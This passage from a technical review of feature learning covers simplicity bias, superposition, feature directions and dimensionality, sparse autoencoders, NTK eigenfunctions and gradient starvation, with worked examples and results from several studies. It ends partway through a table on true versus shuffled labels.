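The importance score may also favour common features. Suppose sky adds 0.5 to a score in 40 per cent of images, and whiskers add 2 in 2 per cent of images. The average contributions are 0.2 and 0.04, so sky counts as five times as important, although whiskers add four times as much when present. If complex features are also rarer, frequency could explain part of the relationship between complexity and importance.

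This method also cannot show that a network ignores a useful property, because a property that leaves no trace in the last hidden layer never enters the list of 10,000. The study does provide evidence that one ordinary network still represents features such as whiskers and insect legs but relies on them less than on colours and lines.

### Simplicity without features

Other researchers measure the complexity of a network's whole function instead of listing features. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, began with functions that take seven binary digits and return 0 or 1. Each function has 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 zeros and ones describes it completely. They estimated a function's complexity, K, by how far the Lempel-Ziv method, which exploits repeated patterns, could compress its string.

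They then drew random weights for a network 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. The probability of a particular function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the function's complexity. But the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ. The two effects cancel, so a network with random weights is about equally likely to compute a function of low, medium or high complexity. A function chosen at random from all 2¹²⁸ would almost always be very complex.

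To test whether this bias helps networks generalise, the researchers weakened it by drawing the starting weights of tanh networks from a wider distribution, which makes complex functions more likely. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The less biased networks made many more mistakes when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. In the less biased networks, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that the networks usually found one of them.

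The preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023) extended the test to MNIST and CIFAR-10. The researchers could not compress a function of images in the same way, so for MNIST they estimated how densely decision boundaries lie around the data. More widely spread starting weights again led to more complex functions and more errors. The advantage of the more biased networks shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the training labels, which made the target more complex. These results support the older use of simplicity bias to explain why large networks do well on new data.

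Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, measured complexity by total variation. They blended one training image into another in small steps and added up the changes in the network's score, ignoring their direction. A score that rises steadily from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1, while one that rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again has a total variation of 3. They averaged total variation over many pairs of images.

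In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and others traced simplicity bias to the architecture, and to ReLU activations in particular. The 2025 study therefore varied the bias by letting an algorithm design a new activation function for each task. The new functions improved image classification only slightly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two similar datasets. When the search started from a ReLU, it arrived at a smooth variant already in wide use.

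The same images gave a different result when the network had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. Networks with newly designed activations were then clearly more accurate, and more complex functions did better. Ordinary networks may therefore be too simple for one task and well suited to another, even when both use the same photographs. Complexity did not fully explain accuracy, though, since some networks with equal total variation differed in accuracy on photographs of house numbers.

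### Frequencies in CLIP models

Chang, Wang and Sun, in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, argue that measures based on output changes do not separate complexity from scale. Between 0 and 1, the functions x and 10x have total variations of 1 and 10, although both are straight lines. A function that rises by 0.1 and falls back five times has a total variation of 1, the same as x. A low value can therefore mean that the function is simple or only that its output changes little.

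Their own measure separates each image into slow changes in brightness and colour (low frequencies), fine detail (high frequencies) and a band in between. They blend one band of an image into the same band of another image and leave the rest unchanged. Sensitivity to a band is the total change in the score, divided by the distance between the two images in that band. The final measure is

ratio = sensitivity to low frequencies / sensitivity to high frequencies

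Multiplying the score by 10 leaves the ratio unchanged. A higher ratio counts as a stronger simplicity bias.

They applied it to CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, after further training on CIFAR-10. To change the strength of the bias, they smoothed the ReLUs in two ResNets and rescaled the activations in a vision transformer.

| Model | Low-frequency sensitivity | High-frequency sensitivity | Ratio | Total variation |
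|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary ReLU | 3.28 | 2.06 | 1.59 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, smoothest | 3.22 | 1.33 | 2.42 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-101, ordinary ReLU | 4.24 | 7.45 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-101, smoothest | 4.03 | 3.00 | 1.34 | 0.24 |
| Vision transformer, original scale | 2.64 | 0.83 | 3.18 | 0.32 |
| Vision transformer, reduced scale | 2.55 | 0.77 | 3.31 | 0.32 |

The ratio responded to these changes, while total variation hardly did. This is good evidence that the ratio is more sensitive, but weaker evidence that it measures simplicity better, because the test assumes that smoother activations strengthen simplicity bias. The ratio also depends on the data and training. Before the extra training, the ratio calculated from average sensitivities over five datasets was slightly higher for ResNet-101 (0.54) than for ResNet-50 (0.47). Afterwards, ResNet-50's ratio was much higher. The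 study is inconsistent about which network has the stronger bias.

Its results on robustness bear on Shah and colleagues' claim that simplicity bias causes both networks' vulnerability to small disturbances and their failures under distribution shift. Strengthening the bias generally made CLIP models easier to attack. Under one standard attack, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 41.2 to 26.6 per cent. But its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two shifted versions of that dataset rose from 90.7 to 92.1 per cent.

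The evidence on distribution shift is less clear for camera-trap photographs of animals. With slightly smoothed ReLUs, ResNet-50's score rose from 42.5 to 46.2 under familiar conditions but fell from 27.4 to 27.0 under shifted ones. These tests also don't isolate the kind of shift Shah and colleagues had in mind, in which one known simple feature stops predicting the label.

### Which property did the network use?

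None of these whole-function measures can identify which property of an image a network used. Mingard and colleagues treat two networks as computing the same function if they give the same labels to all the training and test inputs. A network that uses only colour and one that uses only shape therefore have the same complexity if both label all those inputs correctly. Total variation is calculated from scores instead of labels, but it could also be the same for both networks, because their scores could rise equally steadily as an image of a bear is gradually changed into one of a swan.

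Frequencies are closer to visible properties, but they don't correspond to features either. The low frequencies of a swan photograph contain the white of the bird, its rough outline and the blue of the water, so a high ratio could reflect reliance on colour, shape or background. Because these measures don't test whether an unused property also predicts the label, they can't show that a network has ignored anything useful. Morwani and colleagues' test on Imagenette does check for unused information, but it finds directions without showing what they represent.

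To find out how activation functions affect which features a network uses, Teney and colleagues returned to constructed data and trained fully connected networks on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR. Networks with ReLUs did no better than chance when the digit came from a random class and only the photograph was informative. This fits the suggestion that Addepalli and colleagues found more use of the photographs partly because they averaged the digits instead of swapping them, although the two studies also used different networks.

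Teney and colleagues then designed one activation function to favour the digits and another to favour the photographs, and each shifted the network's reliance as intended. With long enough training, however, the network still came to rely mainly on the digits. To design these functions, they needed validation images in which only the digit or only the photograph predicted the class, and they could make such images only because they already knew the two features.

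## Are features directions in a network's activations, and how many dimensions do they take?

Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a network represents each feature by a direction in the space of its activations. Fel and colleagues relied on this assumption when they extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet-50. If it is true, researchers could look for features inside the network instead of listing them in advance. They could also try to count features by working out how many dimensions each one takes up. In this section, a feature is still a property of the input, and a feature direction is the direction a layer uses to represent it.

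### A sum of directions

Suppose a layer has m units, so its activation vector h is a list of m numbers. According to the proposal,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i for the current input, wᵢ is that feature's fixed direction, and d is the number of features. If a photograph of a swan has a whiteness of 0.9 and a neck length of 0.6, h includes 0.9 times the whiteness direction plus 0.6 times the neck-length direction.

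The idea that features are directions goes back to word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, or lists of numbers. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Such arithmetic does not work for all analogies. Lee and colleagues report that, with one set of embeddings, it gave the right answer for 75 per cent of the analogies in an early test but under 30 per cent in a larger one.

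The sum is linear in the feature values, but the features need not be linear functions of the input, and Elhage and colleagues think they almost certainly are not. For example, no weighted sum of two bits gives their exclusive-or, but a layer of ReLUs can compute it, and the network can then store the result along a single direction. Likewise, a linear probe on a late layer may recover a 7-slab feature perfectly, even though the feature is not a simple function of the input.

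Whether a representation is linear also depends on which features we look for. In the Othello network, linear probes identify a stone's owner much more accurately than its colour. In a comment published with the study by Elhage and colleagues, Neel Nanda explains that earlier researchers could read and edit the board only with a nonlinear probe, which seemed to be evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah, a co-author of the study, suggested that the network might be using different features, stored linearly. Nanda found such features, and when he edited the activations along their directions, the network made moves that were legal on the edited board. The hypothesis could have failed this test, and the successful edits are stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy alone.

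### More features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network stores more than m features by using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data to test whether networks do this, because nobody has a ground truth for the features of a real network.

Each input was a list of n numbers, and each number was a feature by definition. It was 0 with probability S and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list x into m numbers, fewer than n, and then restore it:

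h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of constants. Training minimised the squared errors, each weighted by the importance the researchers had assigned to its feature.

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when the features were active on most inputs. When they were rarely active, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

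The ReLU matters because it removes some of the interference between overlapping directions. When one feature is active, a readout along another feature's direction includes part of it. If the overlap is negative, this interference is negative too, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Errors then arise mainly when several features are active together, which is uncommon if each feature is rarely active.

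The toy model built by Elhage and colleagues is good evidence that training can produce superposition, but not that real networks store features as directions. The researchers gave the model each feature as a separate input and made its encoder linear. They also suspect that the neat geometry is partly specific to the toy model.

### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much room one feature gets, they define its feature dimensionality:

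Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / [(ŵᵢ·w₁)² + (ŵᵢ·w₂)² + … + (ŵᵢ·wₙ)²]

‖wᵢ‖ is the length of wᵢ, and ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the layer represents the feature. The denominator measures how much all the features, including this one, share its direction. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and one that the network has not learned has a dimensionality of 0.

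Suppose two features point in opposite directions along a line, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. Then

D₁ = 1² / [1² + (−1)²] = 1/2

and D₂ is the same. Now suppose three directions of length 1 lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. The product of any two is −1/2, so each feature has

D = 1 / [1 + (−1/2)² + (−1/2)²] = 1 / 1.5 = 2/3

The three dimensionalities add up to 2, the dimension of the plane. The sum can never exceed the number of dimensions, according to a result by Scherlis and colleagues reviewed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, many features ended up with particular fractional dimensionalities, including 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 (the corners of a tetrahedron) and 2/5 (a pentagon).

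However, feature dimensionality doesn't show whether features can be told apart. If two features point in the *same* direction, with w₁ = w₂ = 1, each again has a dimensionality of 1/2, because squaring removes the sign. But the layer then stores only f₁ + f₂, so the two can't be separated. This can happen in the toy model. Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension, leaving out the constants b, and found that the best weights are both about 1/√2 when the features are often active and both important. These weights also give each feature a dimensionality of 1/2.

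### The count depends on the decoder

Shi and colleagues therefore count a feature as stored in superposition only if some decoder can recover its value from h. They measure recovery with R², the share of the feature's variance that the decoder explains. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average value.

Their main example again has two opposite directions on a line. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the layer stores h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It is right unless both features are 1, when they cancel and it reports two zeros. This happens with probability p², and the variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

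R² = 1 − p²/[p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p)

If each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, the ReLU decoder explains 99 per cent of the variance. The best linear decoder explains only half, however rare the features are, because half of the variation in h comes from the other feature. The ReLU decoder loses its advantage when the features are common. If each is active on a third of inputs, it also explains only half.

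From this they define the *packing degree*, the largest number of features that can be read back at once, divided by the number of dimensions m. A set of features counts if each one overlaps with another in the set and a single decoder of the chosen class reads all of them with R² of at least 1 − ε. In the example, a ReLU decoder gives a packing degree of 2 if ε is 0.1 and each feature is active on at most one input in eleven. Linear decoders give 0 for any ε below 1/2. The weights are the same in both cases, so the number of features a layer holds is defined only for a given decoder, permitted error and dataset.

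The choice of decoder also matters in larger layers. If at most k features are active at once, a single linear map needs a width that grows almost as fast as k² to read every such combination. A width proportional to k, apart from logarithmic factors, is enough for a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of h.

This affects how to read the evidence on simplicity bias, much of which comes from linear probes. A low probe score in an early layer doesn't show that the network has lost a feature, because later nonlinear layers might still recover it. This objection is weaker for the last hidden layer, where researchers measured how much information a ResNet-18 retained about the photographs in ten-class MNIST-CIFAR. Only a linear map follows that layer, so a linear probe is a fair test of what information the network could use to compute its class scores.

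### Days of the week on a circle

A position along one direction is a single number, and some properties seem to need more than one. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a k-dimensional feature as a function that assigns k numbers to every input on which it is active. To exclude bundles of unrelated features, they call such a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its numbers into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

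- Separable: a and b are statistically independent.
- Mixture: the inputs fall into two groups whose values do not overlap, and b is always zero in one of them.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it either separable into independent features or a mixture. For example, latitude and longitude might be separable, and "breed of dog", with one direction per breed, would be a mixture.

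Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the researchers use two scores. The separability index is the least information that one part of the feature gives about the other, over all ways of splitting the feature. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that a single projection brings close to zero. If seven equally common breeds each have their own direction, projecting onto one breed's direction gives zero for the other six, so the mixture index is 6/7. If the seven days of the week lie at the corners of a regular heptagon, a straight line passes through at most two of them, so the mixture index is 2/7.

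To find candidates, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, each of which learns a long list of directions. They grouped similar directions for GPT-2, a small language model, into 1,000 clusters. In one cluster, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, as did the months in another and the years of the twentieth century in a third. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, for irreducibility.

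The researchers then tested whether larger models use such circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did.

This shows that the circle is enough to produce the effect once the rest of the layer is neutral, but not that the models normally compute with it. GPT-2 also has clean circles, yet it answers only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Prieto and colleagues, who produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical, and they are unsure why they found so few interpretable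 examples.

Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceding that the toy-model study's definition combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He considers only linearity essential, meaning that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity scales its vector. A circle can satisfy both conditions if every point on it marks a ray from the origin, with stronger activations further out. The GPT-2 clusters fit this description because their strongest component was overall intensity, which makes the shape more like a cone than a circle. Olah also suggests that continuity would be a reason to treat the days as one feature, for example if a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found something close to this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on" a given day lay nearer to the next day.

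Elhage and colleagues give an example of what a truly nonlinear code would look like. It packs two numbers x and y, both between 0 and 1, into a single number t:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z

⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down to a whole number. If Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.82, then t = 0.382, in which the first decimal comes from x and the rest from y. Doubling t does not double the stored value of either x or y. They doubt that large networks use such codes widely, because most of a network's computation is linear. However, Lee and colleagues cite a study by Csordás and colleagues in which recurrent networks stored a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion's. Scaling such a vector changes which position it represents, so not all features obey Olah's rule.

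Olah's reply is a good defence of linearity, but it makes features harder to count. The same circle could be one two-dimensional feature, seven one-dimensional features, or an infinite family of rays. Olah accepts that none of the rays is privileged.

### Curved features and the dictionaries that cover them

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) generalise the sum of directions by letting each term be a point on a curved, low-dimensional surface, or manifold. A direction is the special case in which the surface is a straight ray. In Llama-3.1-8B they found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colours. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. When they moved activations step by step from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the geometry affects behaviour.

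A dictionary can represent a curve with a few entries that span the space containing it, or with many entries that tile it, each responding to a short stretch. Five types of sparse autoencoder produced an inefficient mixture of the two. Their reconstructions kept improving as the researchers allowed more entries per curve, even when the number of entries far exceeded the dimension of the space containing the curve. Among the entries for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. The number of dictionary entries is therefore a poor estimate of the number of features.

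Dictionaries also change with their size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tests whether they provide a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. Adding entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduced its error by about 10 per cent, so the smaller one was incomplete. The larger dictionary's entries could also be broken down. A second autoencoder, trained on the 49,152 entries of a GPT-2 dictionary, explained 55 per cent of their variance using about four of its own 2,304 entries for each. Shi and colleagues caution that this test covered only the entries' directions, not when they are active or what they do.

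Changing only the random seed had a smaller effect. In two dictionaries of 3,072 entries each, 94 per cent of the entries in the first had a counterpart in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, a loose threshold that allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Shi and colleagues also review work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the entries that fail to reappear have little effect individually and lie in subspaces that do reappear. Bhalla and colleagues expect this pattern if features are curved, because a circle can be divided into arcs in many equally good ways.

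The training objective can also produce unstable or misleading entries. Suppose a layer stores "bird" and "swan" along two directions at right angles, and both features have the value 1 when present. A faithful dictionary has an entry for each feature, and both are active for a swan, since every swan is a bird. Another dictionary could have one entry for birds other than swans and one for "swan and bird", so that only one is active for a swan. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but for a swan, a penalty on the total activation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Training therefore favors a "bird" entry that is inactive for swans. Chanin and colleagues derived this effect, called absorption, and found an example in Gemma-2-2B, where an entry for words beginning with S did not respond to "short".

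Defenders of feature directions can fairly blame such failures on the method rather than the idea. Shi and colleagues note that absorption occurs here without any superposition. But without a reliable way to recover the directions, nobody can use them to list or count the features of a real network. Leask advises looking for other methods or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

### Angles depend on the coordinates

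Feature dimensionality and cosine similarity both depend on angles, and Cain (2026) shows in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that angles can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. If the next step multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix W, then for any invertible matrix A we can replace h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so every output stays the same.

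For example, suppose a layer stores two features as h = (f₁, f₂). Their directions are at right angles, and each has a dimensionality of 1. An equivalent network stores (f₁ + f₂, f₂), and its next layer subtracts the second number from the first. The directions are now (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the dimensionalities are 0.5 and 0.8. The packing degree for linear decoders rises from 0 to 1, because it counts only features that overlap. A linear decoder can read both features perfectly in either network.

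Cain applied such changes to small trained networks. In a network trained on handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two inputs' activations changed by 0.13 on average. Cain reports that about 28 per cent of nearest neighbours changed, which corresponds to each input losing between one and two of its ten nearest. The percentage comes from comparing the neighbours an input had both before and after the change with all the neighbours it had at either point.

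One response is that some coordinates are special. Elhage and colleagues accept that a word embedding has no preferred axes, but a ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives the units' own axes a special role. But the angles between directions can still change without changing what the network computes. Doubling a unit's input also doubles its ReLU output, and the next layer can halve its weights on that unit to keep the result the same. Doubling the second of two units this way turns the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (1, 2) and (1, −2), which are not perpendicular.

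Another response is to choose a standard for measuring angles. Park and colleagues proposed the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently have perpendicular directions. According to Lee and colleagues, later work weakened the evidence for this proposal by showing that random concepts are also nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces.

### Readable features and the network's own units

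A network may not compute with a direction even if that direction is stable and has a clear meaning. Suppose a layer represents an animal's colour and shape, with two possible colours and two possible shapes, and the next layer uses them separately. Two features describe this computation, but a sparse dictionary may instead have four entries, one for each combination such as "white and swan-shaped", because then only one entry has to be active at a time. This dictionary would describe the activations accurately, but its entries would not match the two features the network uses.

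Probes can also find properties that the network doesn't use. Hänni and colleagues proved that, if few features are active at once, a suitable linear readout from a wide enough random layer can detect whether any two of the input features are both present. A recognisable meaning is also weak evidence that the network uses a direction. In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated single units of the language model BERT. They found one in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, and in 14 per cent of random sets of sentences.

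The number of entries a dictionary devotes to a direction does not measure that direction's influence on the network's output. Braun and colleagues found a dictionary with 593 entries for the strongest direction at one site in a network, although altering that direction had no effect on the output after the first position in the text. A dictionary trained to preserve the network's output used two entries for it. This is a serious difficulty for studying simplicity bias, since a network could appear to rely on many features when most of the entries describe variation that does not affect its output.

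Defenders answer that researchers can test directions by intervening on them, as Nanda did with the Othello board and Engels and colleagues did with the days of the week. These tests are much better evidence than a probe or a label, but they check only the directions researchers choose to test. They can also fail when a dictionary has found the right direction. In a toy network, Bal (2026) examined 22 features that a dictionary had matched with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In a well-trained dictionary, the entries for 2 of these features never activated when the feature was present, and in a degraded dictionary, the entries for up to 17 never did. Bal could detect these failures because the network's true features were already known.

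## Can features be defined by how a network learns?

Learning theorists define features using the rule that updates a network's weights. These definitions don't require a list of human concepts, and they specify the features exactly for any network and dataset. In this section, a feature is either a function of the input or a combination of weights, and it need not correspond to a property such as colour or shape.

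### One feature for every weight

The simplest of these definitions identifies features with gradients. For each input, we can calculate how fast the network's output changes as one weight increases. This derivative depends on the input, so every weight defines a feature. In a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x, each weight's feature is the input coordinate it multiplies. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, an output weight's feature is the activation of its hidden unit. An input weight's feature is proportional to the input coordinate it multiplies when its hidden unit is active, and zero otherwise.

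A network with ten million weights has ten million such features, one derivative per weight, and they change during training. They also depend on which weights the network uses to represent its function, because rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights can change the derivatives while leaving every output the same. This difference is real, since the rescaled network would respond differently to the next training step, but it concerns how the network will learn rather than what it relies on now.

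### Eigenfunctions, and why some come first

The neural tangent kernel condenses these derivatives into one similarity score for each pair of inputs. For n training inputs, the scores form an n-by-n table K. An eigenvector of K is a list of n numbers, one per input, that multiplication by K only rescales:

Kv = λv

The factor λ is the eigenvalue. An eigenfunction is the equivalent of an eigenvector when the list covers all possible inputs.

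Suppose the training set has four images, with colour c and shape s as follows:

| | White swan | Brown swan | White bear | Brown bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| s | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

A linear model receives each image as the pair (2c, s), which gives colour twice the scale of shape. Its kernel is the dot product of two inputs, 4cc′ + ss′. The white swan's kernel values with the four images are 5, −3, 3 and −5. Multiplying each value by that image's colour and adding the results gives 5 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 16, which is 16 times the white swan's own colour. The same holds for the other three images, so colour is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 16. Shape is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 4, because multiplying by shape instead gives 5 − 3 − 3 + 5 = 4.

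Under squared error, each training step changes the outputs by a small multiple of K times the current errors. Errors that follow an eigenvector therefore shrink in proportion to its eigenvalue. With learning rate η, the error along eigenvector i after time t is

initial error × e^(−ηλᵢt)

If the correct output for each image is c + s and the model starts at zero, the colour error shrinks four times as fast as the shape error. When the colour error has fallen to 1 per cent of its initial size, the shape error is still at 32 per cent.

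In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), Tsilivis and Kempe define a feature as the part of the trained network's output that comes from one eigenvector of the kernel, so the features add up to the whole output. For photographs of cars and planes, the leading features were similar across the kernels of seven architectures. One seemed to follow the image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges. Features that survived small alterations of the image mostly had large eigenvalues, so a very wide network would learn them early.

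The exponential formula requires the kernel to stay fixed, as in the lazy regime. Kunin and colleagues derive an order of learning for two-layer networks that start from very small weights and change internally as they learn. Each inactive unit turns towards the direction in which its output best matches the remaining error. Once a unit has grown large enough to affect the network's output, the active units adjust together, the error drops, and the inactive units respond to the error that remains. The theory predicts that networks learning modular addition (adding as on a clock face) pick up periodic functions in decreasing order of their size in the data's encoding.

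### Gradient starvation

A network that learns colour first can still learn shape. In the formula above, the shape error shrinks at its own rate whatever happens to colour. But most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, where an example the network already classifies confidently produces almost no gradient. If colour is enough to classify a swan, that swan contributes little to learning shape. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", using a model in which a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one.

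Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the idea a formal definition:

1. For each training example, list the derivatives of the output with respect to all the weights at the start of training. Multiply the list by the label, +1 or −1.
2. Stack these lists into a matrix and take its singular value decomposition.
3. Each resulting combination of weights is a feature. Its singular value s is its strength, and the decomposition also gives the amount of the feature in each example.
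4. The network's response z to a feature is the sum, over all examples, of label × output × amount.

Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the trained network's response to j:

dzⱼ/d(sᵢ²) < 0

Their smallest case has two training examples, which contain the first feature in amounts 0.8 and 0.6 and the second in amounts −0.6 and 0.8. With the penalty on large weights set to 1, raising the first feature's strength from 2 to 6 increases the best response to it from 1.46 to 3.62. The best response to the second feature falls from 0.21 to 0.16, although that feature's strength stays at 2.

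Pezeshki and colleagues proved that starvation occurs when two features differ in strength and are slightly coupled, so that each example contains some of both. The proof assumes two classes and a network in the lazy regime. They also observed the effect in an ordinary ReLU network trained on two crescents of points. When the crescents were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network classified points by their horizontal position alone. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

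Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights, which removes the coupling from their equations. On Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label is reversed in the test set, the method raised test accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent. The network still used colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colours, it scored 9.4 per cent, the same as the ordinary network. But it was less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh colour.

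This is good evidence that ordinary training gives useful information about the digit too little influence. It is weaker evidence for the theory's notion of a feature, because the experiment treats colour and digit as features without matching either to a singular vector. The researchers also tuned every method on the test environment, so the accuracies show what the penalty can achieve when such data is available for tuning.

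### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that shortcuts persist under squared error, where the components do not compete as they do in gradient starvation. If so, gradient starvation is not the whole explanation, since shortcuts should then cause much less trouble under squared error. They analyse a linear network trained on clusters of normally distributed points. Most of the data lie in clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label, such as waterbirds on water, and the exceptions lie in small clusters.

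When the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, each centre's direction gives an eigenfunction. Let π be a cluster's share of the data, m the distance of its centre from the origin, and σ² the average variance within clusters. Then

eigenvalue = σ² + πm²

size of its weight after training = πm/(σ² + πm²)

Suppose two clusters hold 90 and 10 per cent of the data, with m = 1 and σ² = 0.1. The eigenvalues are 1.0 and 0.2, so the network learns the larger cluster's direction five times as fast. After training, the weights are 0.9 and 0.5. If the clusters had no spread, both weights would be 1, so the final imbalance depends on the clusters' spread as well as their sizes.

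Lim and colleagues also proved that, as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows, the balance between components approaches the one produced by squared error, so penalising large outputs does not remove the imbalance in this setting. The theory explains a preference for common patterns, but not the preference for a linear block over a slab in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. Every eigenfunction of a linear network is linear in the input, so all of them are equally simple when simplicity is measured by the number of linear pieces.

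To extend the idea to real networks, Lim and colleagues measure the *availability* of a labelling g, a list that assigns +1 or −1 to each image:

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖²·‖K‖)

Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of K. In the example with four images, the availability of colour is 16/√272, or about 0.97, and that of shape is about 0.24. This kind of availability can be calculated for photographs, unlike the kind Hermann and colleagues set when generating their data, but someone must first supply the labelling.

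The researchers trained a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on celebrity photographs, and found that the shortcut label was more available than the true label in both datasets. The difference on Waterbirds was small: 0.018 under squared error, with a spread of 0.008 across runs. In a test on handwritten digits, availability rose when they enlarged a patch that predicted the label.

The Waterbirds result is less convincing than it appears. The researchers chose the shortcut label by looking at what the network predicted for most images in each group. This gave "waterbird on water" against everything else, which depends on the bird as well as the background. It differs from the true label only for waterbirds on land, which are rare in the training set, so the two labels would have differed for only about six images in each random sample of 500 used to measure availability. The trained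 network agreed with the shortcut label on about 83 per cent of test images and with the true label on about 82 per cent. The kernel also changes as a network trains, so a labelling may become more available because the network has started to use it.

Lim and colleagues report a case in which the availability measure fails. They shrank the birds by 40 per cent and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. Its test predictions were closer to the background label than to the true label, yet the background was consistently less available. The network had first learned to call every bird a landbird, since most of them were. This rule was also a shortcut, and it matched the true label more closely than it did the background label. Availability can therefore miss a shortcut that the network learns later but relies on more, when several are present.

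Pretraining can also reverse the result. On pictures of dogs and cats in which fur colour usually matched the species, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on fur colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on species. Availability tracked this difference.

### True labels and shuffled labels

Theorists also use gradients and kernels to measure whether a network has learned features at all. Göring, London and colleagues tested such measures in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) by training networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones. With shuffled labels, a network can memorise the training set but cannot learn anything that would help on new data. A measure of useful feature learning should therefore distinguish the two cases.

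They used CIFAR-10 and a staircase function of 30 inputs, each +1 or −1. The function adds up eight products, starting with single inputs and building up to a product of seven. The three kinds of measure were:

- The change in the neural tangent kernel between the start and end of training.
- The number of eigenfunctions of the last hidden layer's kernel needed to account for 95 per cent of the network's output. This kernel compares two inputs by their activations instead of their gradients.
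- Feature dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that a layer devotes to one feature.

On CIFAR-10, the change in the tangent kernel did not distinguish true from shuffled labels. On the staircase function, it distinguished them once there were about 3,000 training examples. But the difference disappeared when the researchers multiplied the network's output by 100, which pushes training towards the lazy regime. Test error hardly changed, so the network could generalise about as well without this supposed sign of good features. The measure based on the last layer did not distinguish the labels on either dataset.

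Göring and colleagues computed feature dimensionality only for the staircase function:

| Training examples | Test loss, true labels | Test loss, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 20,000 | 0.0000002 | 6.4 |

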